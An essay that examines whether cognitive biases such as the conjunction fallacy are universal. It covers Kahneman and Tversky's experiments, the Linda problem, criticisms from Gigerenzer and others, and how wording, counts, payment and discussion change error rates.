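# Are Cognitive Biases Universal, and Could Anyone Be Immune to Them?

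## What is a cognitive bias, and what does it mean to call one universal?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as a rule of probability. People who share a bias tend to err in the same direction, rather than in all directions as careless people do, so a psychologist can predict the error. The modern study of such errors began around 1970 with two Israeli psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their work spread into economics, medicine and law, and Kahneman received the Nobel memorial prize in economics for it in 2002, six years after Tversky's death.

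Popular accounts usually add that these biases affect everyone. Some readers take this to mean that human beings are prone to them, and others that they themselves make the error every time they could. Good evidence for the first claim may be no evidence for the second.

### Heuristics, biases and norms

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people handle uncertain questions with a small number of heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one and usually give a serviceable answer. For example, people use sharpness as a clue to distance, because near objects generally look sharper than far ones. This makes them overestimate distances in haze, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them in very clear air. A bias is an error like this, which a heuristic produces under particular conditions and in a particular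 direction.

To call an answer an error, we need a standard to measure it against. Psychologists call this standard the norm, and they take it from logic, probability theory, or expected value (the average payoff of a gamble over many plays). A single probability judgement is hard to check this way, because two people with different knowledge can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event, and often nobody can say which is right. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, avoided this problem by testing whether a person's judgements were consistent with each other. Probability theory seldom fixes the chance of a single event, but it does limit which combinations of probabilities one person can consistently hold.

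Psychologists use "bias" in a wider sense than everyday English does. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends something close to this sense in *Bias*, where he treats a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer of the book objects that this definition is too broad, because we would ordinarily call a referee who favours one team biased, but not someone who always makes the same mistake in logic. The objection seems right about ordinary English, but in the psychologists' sense a cognitive bias need not involve prejudice or self-interest, and a scrupulously fair person can have many of them.

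### The Linda problem

The best-known demonstration describes an imaginary woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear protests. People are then asked which of two statements about her is more probable.

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

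The norm here is the conjunction rule: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In words, two things can never be more probable together than either is alone. The proof takes one line. Every bank teller either is or is not active in the feminist movement, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist),

and the last term cannot be less than zero.

Counting shows the same thing. Imagine 1,000 women who all fit Linda's description, of whom 20 are bank tellers and 16 of those 20 are active feminists. The chance that a woman picked at random from the thousand is a teller is 2%, and the chance that she is a feminist teller is 1.6%. If all 20 tellers were feminists, the two chances would be equal, but there can never be more feminist tellers than tellers. The problem suits a test of bias well because the rule holds whatever a person believes about Linda, bank tellers or feminists.

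Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which of the two statements was more probable, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Reversing the order of the statements for half the students made no difference. Judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone is now called the conjunction fallacy.

They explained this by a heuristic they named representativeness, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a description or stereotype. Linda does not resemble a typical bank teller, but she looks somewhat more like a feminist one. When the researchers asked a separate group of 88 students to rank eight statements about Linda purely by resemblance, 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". (The two figures of 85% come from different students answering different questions.) This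 ranking is reasonable as a judgment of resemblance, since adding a detail can make a portrait more lifelike. It becomes an error only when it serves as an answer about probability. The description of Linda seems to cause the error, because when the researchers left it out and introduced her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost all respondents obeyed the rule.

Psychologists still argue over whether the students understood the question as the researchers meant it. If many did not, some of the 85% made no error in reasoning.

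### Other biases, and the norms behind them

A handful of other biases will come up repeatedly.

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, which combines prior odds with new evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher for the participants told there were 70 engineers, but both sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities.

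Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes which one people choose. When told that a disease threatens 600 people, most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most people prefer the gamble.

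Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-averse person might refuse a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails, although its expected value is positive. This is less clearly an error than the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem, because a person may simply dislike losing, and expected value is a weaker standard for judging preferences than the conjunction rule is for judging beliefs.

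Overconfidence is being more certain than one's knowledge justifies. The norm is calibration, in which stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. In most of the early studies, it fell outside about 30% of the time.

The truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. Hearing a statement again, without a new source or argument, is not further evidence that it is true.

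### Four things "universal" can mean

Calling a bias universal can mean any of four things, from weakest to strongest. The capacity claim is that every normal human mind has the heuristic that can produce the error, but it leaves open how often the error occurs. The population claim is that the average answer leans in the predicted direction in every human population, among Canadian students and Kenyan farmers alike. The person claim is that every person leans in that direction over many occasions. The every-case claim is that every person makes the error every time the question arises.

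An effect can hold on average in a population without holding for every person in it. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, illustrate this with handedness. If we measured how much farther each person throws a ball with the right hand than with the left, the average difference would be positive, because most people are right-handed. But for left-handers, around 9% of people, the true difference may well be negative, and retesting would not change that. Rouder and Haaf contrast this with the startle reflex, which grows stronger with a louder noise. They argue that it is hard to conceive of a person who truly startles more at soft sounds than at loud ones, so what holds on average plausibly holds for everybody. A researcher cannot tell from the average alone whether a given bias is like handedness or like startle.

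The claims also depend on one another in a lopsided way. If the every-case claim is true of a bias, the person claim must be true of it as well, and if every person leans one way then so does the average of every population. Refutation runs the other way. A single right answer from a single person finishes off the every-case claim and does no damage at all to the population claim. The capacity claim is partly independent of the rest, because a person could have the heuristic and check its results so reliably that no error ever reached the surface. (Whether people like that would count against the theory is a question for later.)

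Of the 142 students, about 121 chose the feminist bank teller and about 21 did not. This supports the capacity claim, since most of the students made the mistake that representativeness predicts, and the others may have felt the same pull and overruled it. Still, students at one Canadian university are a limited sample of normal human minds. The answers also support the population claim for this one population, since they lean heavily in the predicted direction. But Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had built their problems to elicit errors, so the 85% error rate is weak evidence of how often people go wrong in ordinary life.

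The every-case claim is simply false. Twenty-one people had the opportunity to commit the fallacy and did not.

The 21 correct answers to the Linda problem refute the every-case claim, but they give only a first reason to doubt the person claim, because each student answered once. The 85% error rate could arise because every student has an 85% chance of error on any problem of this kind, in which case nobody is immune and the 21 were lucky. It could also arise because 121 students always make the error and 21 never do. Giving each student three comparable problems would help tell these possibilities apart. If everyone has the same 85% chance of error and the answers are independent, the probability that a given student gets all three right is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3%, so we would expect fewer than one of the 142 students to do so. If 21 students are free of the bias, we would expect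 those 21 to get all three right.

### Comparing people with themselves, or with other people

A study's design also affects how much it can reveal about an individual. In a within-subjects design, each participant answers both versions of a question, and the researcher compares that person's answers. In a between-subjects design, a different group answers each version, and the researcher compares the groups. The two-statement Linda problem is a within-subjects test because each student saw both statements, so picking the conjunction showed that the individual student had broken the rule.

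In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman ran a between-subjects test of the same rule, asking 245 students about events that might happen in 1983. Half of them estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The earthquake is only one of many ways such a flood could happen, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. Yet the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, and 2.2% for the flood alone. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large guesses.)

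Each student in the study rated only one of the two events. A student who put the earthquake and flood at 5% would be incoherent only if she also put a North American flood at less than 5%, and nobody asked her about that. If all the students would have rated the flood at least as likely as the earthquake and flood, the averages should have come out the other way round, chance aside. Some of them must therefore have been disposed to break the rule, but the results don't show which ones.

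Most of the classic demonstrations have this structure, including the engineers and lawyers and the wheel of fortune. A man who saw 65 on the wheel and then guessed 45% may have raised his guess by twenty points because of the wheel, or he might have said 45% anyway. *Description, prediction and causation*, a paper on methods in developmental psychology, sets out how statisticians describe this problem in general. The effect of a treatment on one person is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it, and nobody can observe both at once. Researchers therefore use the average effect across people, which they can treat as the effect on each person only by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone.

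Within-subjects designs have a drawback, since a person who sees both versions side by side may notice how they conflict with the answer and correct it. Tversky and Kahneman therefore thought the between-subjects test might give a more realistic picture of everyday reasoning. A physician or a judge normally considers one case, without a second version to compare it with.

A within-subjects design also doesn't help much if the researcher reports only the average. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, made up scores for 50 people who each took a test twice. In one version, all 50 improved, by an average of 57.36 points. In another, the average gain was the same and the usual significance test was again overwhelmingly positive, but six people got worse. A reader who saw only the averages couldn't tell the two groups apart. To find out whether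 a bias holds for everybody, researchers have to measure each person repeatedly and examine each person's results separately.

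## Why did Kahneman and Tversky expect everyone, experts included, to make these errors?

Kahneman and Tversky began by examining their own intuitions. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, his 2011 book for general readers, Kahneman traces their work to a seminar he taught in Jerusalem in 1969, where Tversky spoke about whether people have a good intuitive grasp of statistics. Both men had taught and used statistics for years, yet both decided that their own intuitions were poor. They trusted results from small samples too readily and collected too few observations in their research.

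For years afterwards they invented questions and compared the first answers that came to mind, including answers they knew to be wrong. They once found that they had made the same predictions about the careers of several toddlers they both knew, such as that an argumentative three-year-old would become a lawyer. They knew the predictions were absurd but still found them appealing. They believed that many other people would share any intuition the two of them had in common.

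Testing questions on themselves was a good way for Kahneman and Tversky to find biases, but it could not show how many people were free of them. They had little reason to study a question that fooled neither of them, so their method favoured errors that experts make too. Two people are also a very small sample. An error that 80% of people make will fool both members of a random pair 64% of the time, so both men could easily have been drawn to a wrong answer that one person in five would not find tempting.

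The claim that nearly everyone makes these errors therefore needs more support, and Kahneman, Tversky and later writers offered four arguments for it. First, intuitive errors resemble visual illusions, which persist after people learn about them. Second, trained people make the errors too. Third, fast intuition produces wrong answers that people often fail to check with slower thinking. Fourth, people have limited time and memory, and their minds evolved to take shortcuts.

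### The analogy with visual illusions

Kahneman had a background in the psychology of perception and often used illusions to explain his work. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nobel Prize winner discusses judgment and intuition* (2008), he told an audience that people who see two identical lines often insist that one is shorter. Measuring the lines does not make them look equal.

In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) used the example of the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint. He noted that almost nobody can see it any other way, even after learning exactly how it is built, though he mentioned one reported exception from 1961. If intuitive judgement works like vision, learning about a bias should not make the tempting answer less tempting. People also have broadly similar visual systems, although some illusions are stronger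 in some societies than in others, so we might expect them to have similar intuitions.

Tversky and Kahneman also argued that the same mental mechanisms produce both valid and invalid judgements, in thought as in vision. On this view, anyone who can tell that a description fits a stereotype has the mechanism that makes the feminist bank teller seem probable, so the bias is not a separate fault that some people might lack.

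An illusion affects how things look, but it need not affect what people conclude. A person who has measured the two lines still sees a difference, but correctly reports that there is none. Kahneman acknowledged in his lecture that he and Tversky had missed this point when they originally compared heuristics to hazy mountains. Most people don't allow for haze when they judge a mountain's distance, but they could, because they know whether the day is hazy.

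So the analogy supports the claim that everyone has the heuristic, but not the claim that everyone tends to make the error. Someone who always felt drawn to the feminist bank teller answer but always overruled it would fit the analogy.

### Errors among trained people

If people made these errors only because they had never learned the rules, experts should not make them. Kahneman and Tversky tested this in their first joint article, published in 1971, by giving a questionnaire to psychologists at professional meetings. The respondents included the writers of two statistics textbooks.

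In one question, an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. The result was z = 2.23, where z measures how far a result lies from what chance would give on average. The researcher now tests 10 more people. What is the probability that this second group, taken by itself, will also give a significant result on a one-tailed test (one that looks for an effect only in the expected direction)?

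The median answer was 85%. A more reasonable answer is 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. The 48% figure assumes that the true effect is as large as the one the researcher observed, which is the natural guess. For an effect of a given size, z grows with the square root of the number of people, so a group half as large should give a z of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58. The threshold for significance on this test is 1.645, so the second group will fall short slightly more than half the time. For 85% to be right, the true effect would have to be about 70% larger than the observed one. A researcher might have independent reasons to expect that, but the question included none.

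Financial incentives do not seem to remove this kind of error. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, offered them in experiments and found that participants still overestimated how often short runs of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails.

In their 1974 review, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases as laypeople "when they think intuitively". Statistical training protected people from elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a long run of red at roulette, but not from similar mistakes in problems where the relevant rule was harder to spot.

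In the Linda problem, statistical training reduced errors only when the question was put more plainly. Tversky and Kahneman first asked three groups to rank eight statements about Linda by probability. The list included "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", but nothing drew attention to the relation between them. The conjunction fallacy was committed by 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics, 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. In a plainer version, people rated the probability of the statements on a nine-point scale. This time 82% of untrained undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

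Subject expertise helped even less. The same paper tested 103 internists, doctors who specialise in adult medicine. In one problem, a 55-year-old woman had a blood clot in her lungs after gallbladder surgery, and the doctors ranked six possible conditions by how likely she was to experience them. One was partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such a patient, and another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, doctors who saw both items ranked the combination above the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time on average, ranging from 73% to 100%.

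When the researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had read "partial paralysis", 60 said they had taken it to be one of several symptoms the patient might have. The doctors had therefore not simply misread it as "partial paralysis and nothing else". The researchers also discussed the answers with another 24 physicians, who had made the same mistakes. These physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

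Doctors are susceptible to framing effects too. Kahneman's lecture describes a 1982 study in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read that 90% of surgical patients survive the short term, and others read the equivalent statement that 10% die immediately. Surgery was considerably more popular among those given the survival rate, and the effect was as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

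These studies rule out ignorance as the whole explanation, and they extend the population claim (that the average answer leans the predicted way) to groups we might have expected to avoid these errors. They do not establish the person claim. Nine psychologists gave roughly the right probability, and 64% of the trained students avoided the fallacy in the plainer Linda problem. Even on the problem that every doctor got wrong, each doctor answered only once. The framing study cannot show that any particular doctor was susceptible, because each person read only one description.

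### Why experience does not teach people better

Tversky and Kahneman explained that people keep making these errors through a working life full of uncertain judgements because they seldom record their experience in a form that would reveal the errors. Suppose only half of the predictions a woman calls 90% certain come true. She could discover this by collecting those predictions and counting how many came true, but people do not naturally group events by how probable they once thought them.

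People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Experienced flight instructors told the researchers that when they praised a trainee for an exceptionally smooth landing, the next was usually worse, and when they criticised a rough one, the next was usually better. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise backfires. But an unusually good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one will usually be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructor says, an effect called regression toward the mean. Because the instructors praised good landings and criticised bad ones, their daily experience seemed to confirm their mistaken belief.

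In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, an interview with Sara Frueh (2022), Kahneman said that insurance underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium, yet grow more confident over the years. He thought they gained confidence from agreeing with their own earlier decisions.

These obstacles are common to most people in most jobs, which is a reason to expect errors to be widespread. They are also obstacles that a determined person could remove by keeping a tally. (Whether training of this sort can cure a bias is a separate question.)

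### Fast intuition and weak checking

By 2002 Kahneman was explaining the errors with two kinds of thinking, which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had labelled System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. The labels refer to kinds of mental process, not two separate agents in the head.

On this account, people answer wrongly only when their intuition produces a wrong answer and deliberate thought fails to correct it. A puzzle from Kahneman's collaborator Shane Frederick separates these two failures. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

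In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. Nearly all say they first think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Frederick found that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered wrongly. These students could certainly add 10 cents to $1.10, so Kahneman took their errors as evidence that people check their first thoughts only lightly.

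The puzzle also shows why it matters which universal claim we mean. If the reports are accurate, nearly all the students felt tempted, which fits the capacity claim very well. But only about half gave the tempting answer.

Kahneman thinks people don't check their answers more often because they don't notice they have answered a different question. A student who judges how well Linda resembles a feminist bank teller believes she is judging probability, and she feels confident, so nothing prompts her to stop and think. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found evidence for this in their work on framing. People who were more inclined to think hard gave more consistent answers than others when they saw both versions of a problem, but they were as susceptible to framing as everyone else when each person saw only one version.

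In ordinary life we usually see only one version of a problem, so even clever and careful people may not notice that it needs careful thought. This is perhaps the best reason to expect them to make these errors. It would also explain why statistical training did not help the students who ranked eight statements about Linda but greatly helped those who saw the plainer version.

Still, the two-system account gives reason to expect differences between people. Kahneman cited evidence that deliberate thought checks intuition less well when people are short of time, doing a second task, working at the wrong time of day for them, or in a good mood. It checks intuition better in people with higher intelligence or more exposure to statistics. If checking varies this much, error rates should vary too, and some people may check a certain kind of judgement so reliably that they almost never get it wrong.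 The account therefore supports the capacity claim, and the population claim where nothing prompts a check, but leaves the person claim open.

This explanation also assumes that everyone's intuition produces the same wrong answer. Kahneman noted that practice changes what comes to mind, which is why a chess master sees a position differently from a novice. Someone whose first thought on the bat-and-ball problem was 5 cents, the right answer, would have no error to correct.

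### Kahneman as his own example

Kahneman often cited himself as evidence that knowledge does not change intuition. When the writer Sam Harris asked whether five decades of research had changed him, he replied "Not at all" and added that he was still very overconfident, according to the finance blog A Wealth of Common Sense. In another remark, reproduced on the website QuoteProject, he said that, apart from some effects of age, his intuitive thinking was as prone as ever to overconfidence, extreme predictions and the planning fallacy (the tendency to expect plans to go better than similar plans usually do).

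He gave Frueh an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. He was about to fly to France, which had only a hundred cases, and that did not seem like much to him. But cases were doubling every couple of days, and at that rate a hundred becomes 12,800 in two weeks.

Few people have known more about these errors than Kahneman or had more reason to avoid them, so his reports deserve some weight as evidence that reading about biases is not enough to remove them. But he was one man describing his impressions, not comparing test scores from 1969 and 2019. Although his admissions were modest, they also agreed with his own theory. And he was talking about his intuitions, so he may have become much better at catching mistaken ones without noticing any change in what first came to mind.

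### Limited minds and evolved shortcuts

The most general argument relies little on experiments. To be immune to framing, a person would have to recognise every case where two descriptions amount to the same thing. Kahneman pointed out that few of us can see that "137 × 24" and "3,288" are the same number without working it out. There are endless ways to describe any decision, and nobody has time to translate them all into a standard form. Invariance means making the same choice however someone describes the options, and Kahneman concluded that it "cannot be achieved by a finite mind."

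This argument seems right, and it applies to every human being, including those no psychologist has tested. But it shows only that every person will be inconsistent somewhere. It doesn't show where, or that people will lean in the same direction. Everyone could have some bias without there being one bias that everyone has, just as everyone has a birthday but not the same one. The person claim is about particular biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, so this argument doesn't establish it.

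Evolution might explain why everyone would make these errors. In *Biases*, his introduction to a collection of essays on rationality, Bensinger describes cognitive biases as "a basic part of how humans in general think". He says our brains evolved to use rough shortcuts that are often right, and biases are the consistent mistakes that result. If all humans inherited the same shortcuts, they should tend to make the same mistakes.

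Evidence from other primates can help show whether people inherit such tendencies or learn them. In 2006 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologists Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported experiments in which capuchin monkeys traded tokens for pieces of apple. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece and half the time added another. The other showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred the experimenter who started with one piece, as if they disliked losing a piece more than they liked gaining one.

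The ancestors of capuchins separated from ours more than 30 million years ago, so if monkeys and humans share loss aversion, human culture is unlikely to be its only source. But Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2008 that the monkeys may have been avoiding a delay rather than a loss, since taking a piece away takes time. The experiments also involved only a few animals and don't bear on errors that depend on language, such as the one in the Linda problem.

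Our shared evolutionary history gives us some reason to accept the capacity claim, but natural selection can leave a minority who lack a tendency or have the opposite one. Handedness, for example, has a long history in our species, and some people are still left-handed.

### Could a mind that can learn anything have fixed biases?

Some followers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch reject the evolutionary argument altogether. They start from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any programme, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that human minds are universal in a similar way, and can in principle come to understand anything that anyone can understand.

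Deutsch's followers object that inborn heuristics do not fit this picture. A mind built from fixed rules could create some kinds of knowledge but not others, and they think such a mind would be very hard to build, because a system that can create some knowledge can create all of it. They also think people get their ways of reasoning from ideas, which they can criticise and replace, rather than from genes. If so, a bias is only a bad idea that somebody has not yet given up.

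The usual reply is that general computing power does not remove built-in defaults. A laptop can run any programme, but it still opens photographs in the manufacturer's chosen application until its owner changes the setting. Universality concerns what a mind could eventually do with the right programme, so a universal mind can still be biased in what it does in the first few seconds with the programme it has. About half of the students who tried the bat-and-ball puzzle got it wrong, although every reader of the puzzle can do the sum.

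Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "bounded rationality", which Kahneman used in the title of his lecture. The objectors take it to mean that some kinds of knowledge lie permanently beyond us. Kahneman's argument depends only on the weaker idea that people have limited time, memory and attention, and a universal computer has such limits too. The claim that these errors are widespread also doesn't depend on where biases come from. 85% of those Canadian students chose the feminist bank teller, whether or not people learn all their biases from the ideas around them.

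The objection does count against the view that a bias must be permanent because it is natural. If people can learn any rule and apply it to their own thoughts, then a person could in principle get rid of any given bias, at least in the answers she gives. This is compatible with Kahneman's point about finite minds, because she might still not have the time to overcome every bias.

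## Do the errors come from people's minds or from the questions they are asked?

So far, we have treated wrong answers as evidence about the people who gave them. But error rates on these problems change a great deal with the wording. If a bias appears with one wording and disappears with another, it may seem universal more because of how researchers ask the question than because of how people think.

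The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued this for more than thirty years. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recalls a 1990 talk he gave at Stanford, in Tversky's department. He told the audience that many supposed errors break no rule that people are obliged to follow, and that the errors largely disappear when researchers ask about counts of people ("how many out of 100?") instead of the probability of a single case.

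### One medical test, stated two ways

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If someone tests positive and you know nothing else about her, what is the chance that she has the disease? *Ending the Rationality Wars*, by the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, describes a 1978 study that gave this problem to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. The right answer is about 2%, and only 18% of them came close to it. Another 45% said 95%, which is the chance that a healthy person tests negative.

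If we assume that the test never misses a real case, Bayes' rule gives

P(disease, given a positive test) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.02.

The same problem can be stated in counts. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. So only 1 of the 51 people who test positive is sick, or about 2%.

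The counts make the calculation easier because they already include the rarity of the disease, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that we cannot say whether the mind has a method for this kind of reasoning until we specify the form in which the method takes its information. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who study the evolution of the mind, suggested that the form might be counts because our ancestors met events one at a time and could tally them, but never met a percentage.

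When Cosmides and Tooby gave people a version of the Harvard problem that used counts, 76% got it right, up from 18%. Their version also made clear that the test catches every real case and that a lottery had picked the people tested, so the counts may not explain the whole increase.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report a study in which physicians estimated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Given probabilities, 8% came close to the right answer, and given counts, 46% did. Counts helped a lot, but more than half of the doctors still misjudged a kind of test result that doctors routinely have to interpret.

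### Which rule did people break?

Gigerenzer's objection to the norms starts from a long dispute about what probability is. On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in a large class that turn out a certain way. Linda is one woman, so for a strict frequentist "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning, and ranking it below something else can't break the laws of probability. Gigerenzer accepts that people may assign probabilities to single cases, but he objects to making that a norm for everyone, because some of the most distinguished statisticians of the twentieth century would then be guilty of bias.

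Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, called this position "normative agnosticism" and thought it far too permissive. We may not be able to put a number on one man's chance of dying, but he is surely less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people would call that statement true, not meaningless. The conjunction rule doesn't require numbers either, because Linda cannot be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller.

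Samuels and colleagues add that if the Linda question were nonsense, the right response would be "Huh?". People who felt forced to answer it would presumably choose more or less at random, and 85% of them would not choose the same option. So the frequentist argument does not excuse the students, even if frequentism is correct.

The objection works better against some other biases. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) uses coin tossing as an example. Most people think that heads-heads-tails (HHT) is a likelier string than heads-heads-heads (HHH). Psychologists have called this an error, because three tosses of a fair coin produce each string with probability 1/8. But if we toss the coin four times and look for either string anywhere in the result, four of the 16 possible sequences contain HHT (HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT) and only three contain HHH (HHHH, HHHT and THHH).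 In 20 tosses, HHHT has about a 75% chance of appearing at least once, and HHHH has about a 50% chance.

So a person who has watched many coin tosses is right that she will come across the mixed string more often. She is wrong only if the question is about exactly three tosses, as Gigerenzer agrees. Whether her answer shows a bias depends on which question she thought she was answering. Gigerenzer makes a similar point about framing effects. A surgeon who chooses to say "90% survive" rather than "10% die" may be hinting at something, and a patient who responds to the hint is not making a logical error.

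### What people may hear in "bank teller"

The most common objection to the Linda problem is also that people may have answered a different question from the one intended. When the two statements appear side by side, a reader may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, 20 were tellers and 16 of those were feminists. On this reading, "feminist bank teller" describes 16 women and "bank teller" describes 4, so "feminist bank teller" is the right answer.

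Tversky and Kahneman considered this possibility and tried several ways of ruling it out. In one, they changed the plain statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was also an active feminist. With this wording, 57% of people made the error, compared with 82% on the same rating scale without the extra words. Some of the original errors may have been misreadings, but most people still got it wrong.

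They also showed the two statements to separate groups, each in a list with other statements about Linda. People who see "bank teller" without "feminist bank teller" have little reason to take it to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Undergraduates still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable on average (3.3, where 1 is the most probable) than the bank teller (4.4). Students who saw both statements gave them the same average ranks.

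Another test used tennis. In 1980, 93 people ranked several possible results for Björn Borg, then the dominant player, if he reached the next Wimbledon final. 72% thought it more likely that he would "lose the first set but win the match" than that he would "lose the first set". The researchers then gave 56 other people lists of set results, such as lost-won-won-lost-won, and asked which descriptions each list fitted. Nearly all of them counted a match that Borg went on to win as a match in which he lost the first set, provided he had lost it. They understood the plain description in the inclusive sense, which makes the 72% hard to explain as a misreading. (They were not the same people, however, and they were sorting results rather than predicting them.)

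"Probable" might itself be the trouble, since in ordinary speech it can mean "plausible" or "well supported". So Tversky and Kahneman wrote a problem without the word, and without "and". A die has four green faces and two red ones. Someone will roll it 20 times, and you win $25 if the sequence you choose turns up on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with a G in front. Whenever the second turns up, the first has too, so the second can never be the better bet. By my arithmetic, the first has about a one in eight chance of appearing in 20 rolls, and the second about one in twelve. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the second, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing. The second sequence looks more typical of the die because it has a larger share of greens.

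This is the best evidence that the conjunction fallacy is not just a matter of language, but it doesn't show that people don't know the conjunction rule. Interviews suggested that few of the students had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When the researchers showed 88 other students an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the correct argument. The same approach helped much less with the Linda problem, where 65% of students found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the argument from logic.

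### Counts, payments and discussion

Using counts instead of percentages reduces the conjunction fallacy as well as errors about medical tests. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, so it can't be larger, but 65% of students gave it a higher figure. When the question was "how many of the 100 participants?", 25% made this error. The rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

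Paying people for correct answers and letting them talk to each other also reduce errors. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement Linda problem to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some answered alone, and others could discuss the problem in pairs or trios before answering individually. Some received $2 whatever they answered, and others received $4 only if they were right. The table gives the share who chose the feminist bank teller.

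| | No reward for a right answer | $4 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1% | 33.0% |
| In pairs | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| In trios | 25.6% | 10.4% |

Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics, since people usually discuss important decisions and have money at stake. That seems too strong to me. The students who could earn $4 also learned that there was a correct answer. Few real decisions come with that hint, which is useful when a question seems to ask for an impression. One of Tversky and Kahneman's students, after admitting the error, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A third of the people working alone still got it wrong. The $25 prize also made no difference to the bets on the die, where the relation between the options was harder to see.

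Discussion also helped less than it might have. If 58.1% of people fail alone, and anyone who sees the answer always convinces the others, the error rate in trios should be 0.581³, or about 20%, but it was 25.6%. In some groups, someone probably saw the right answer but failed to persuade the others.

When the researchers deleted the word "single" from Linda's description, the error rate among people who worked alone without a reward dropped from 58.1% to 35.8%. Even 58.1% is well below the 85% that Tversky and Kahneman found with the same two statements. So it makes little sense to ask what share of people "have" the conjunction fallacy without specifying the question and the conditions.

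### Kahneman and Tversky's answer

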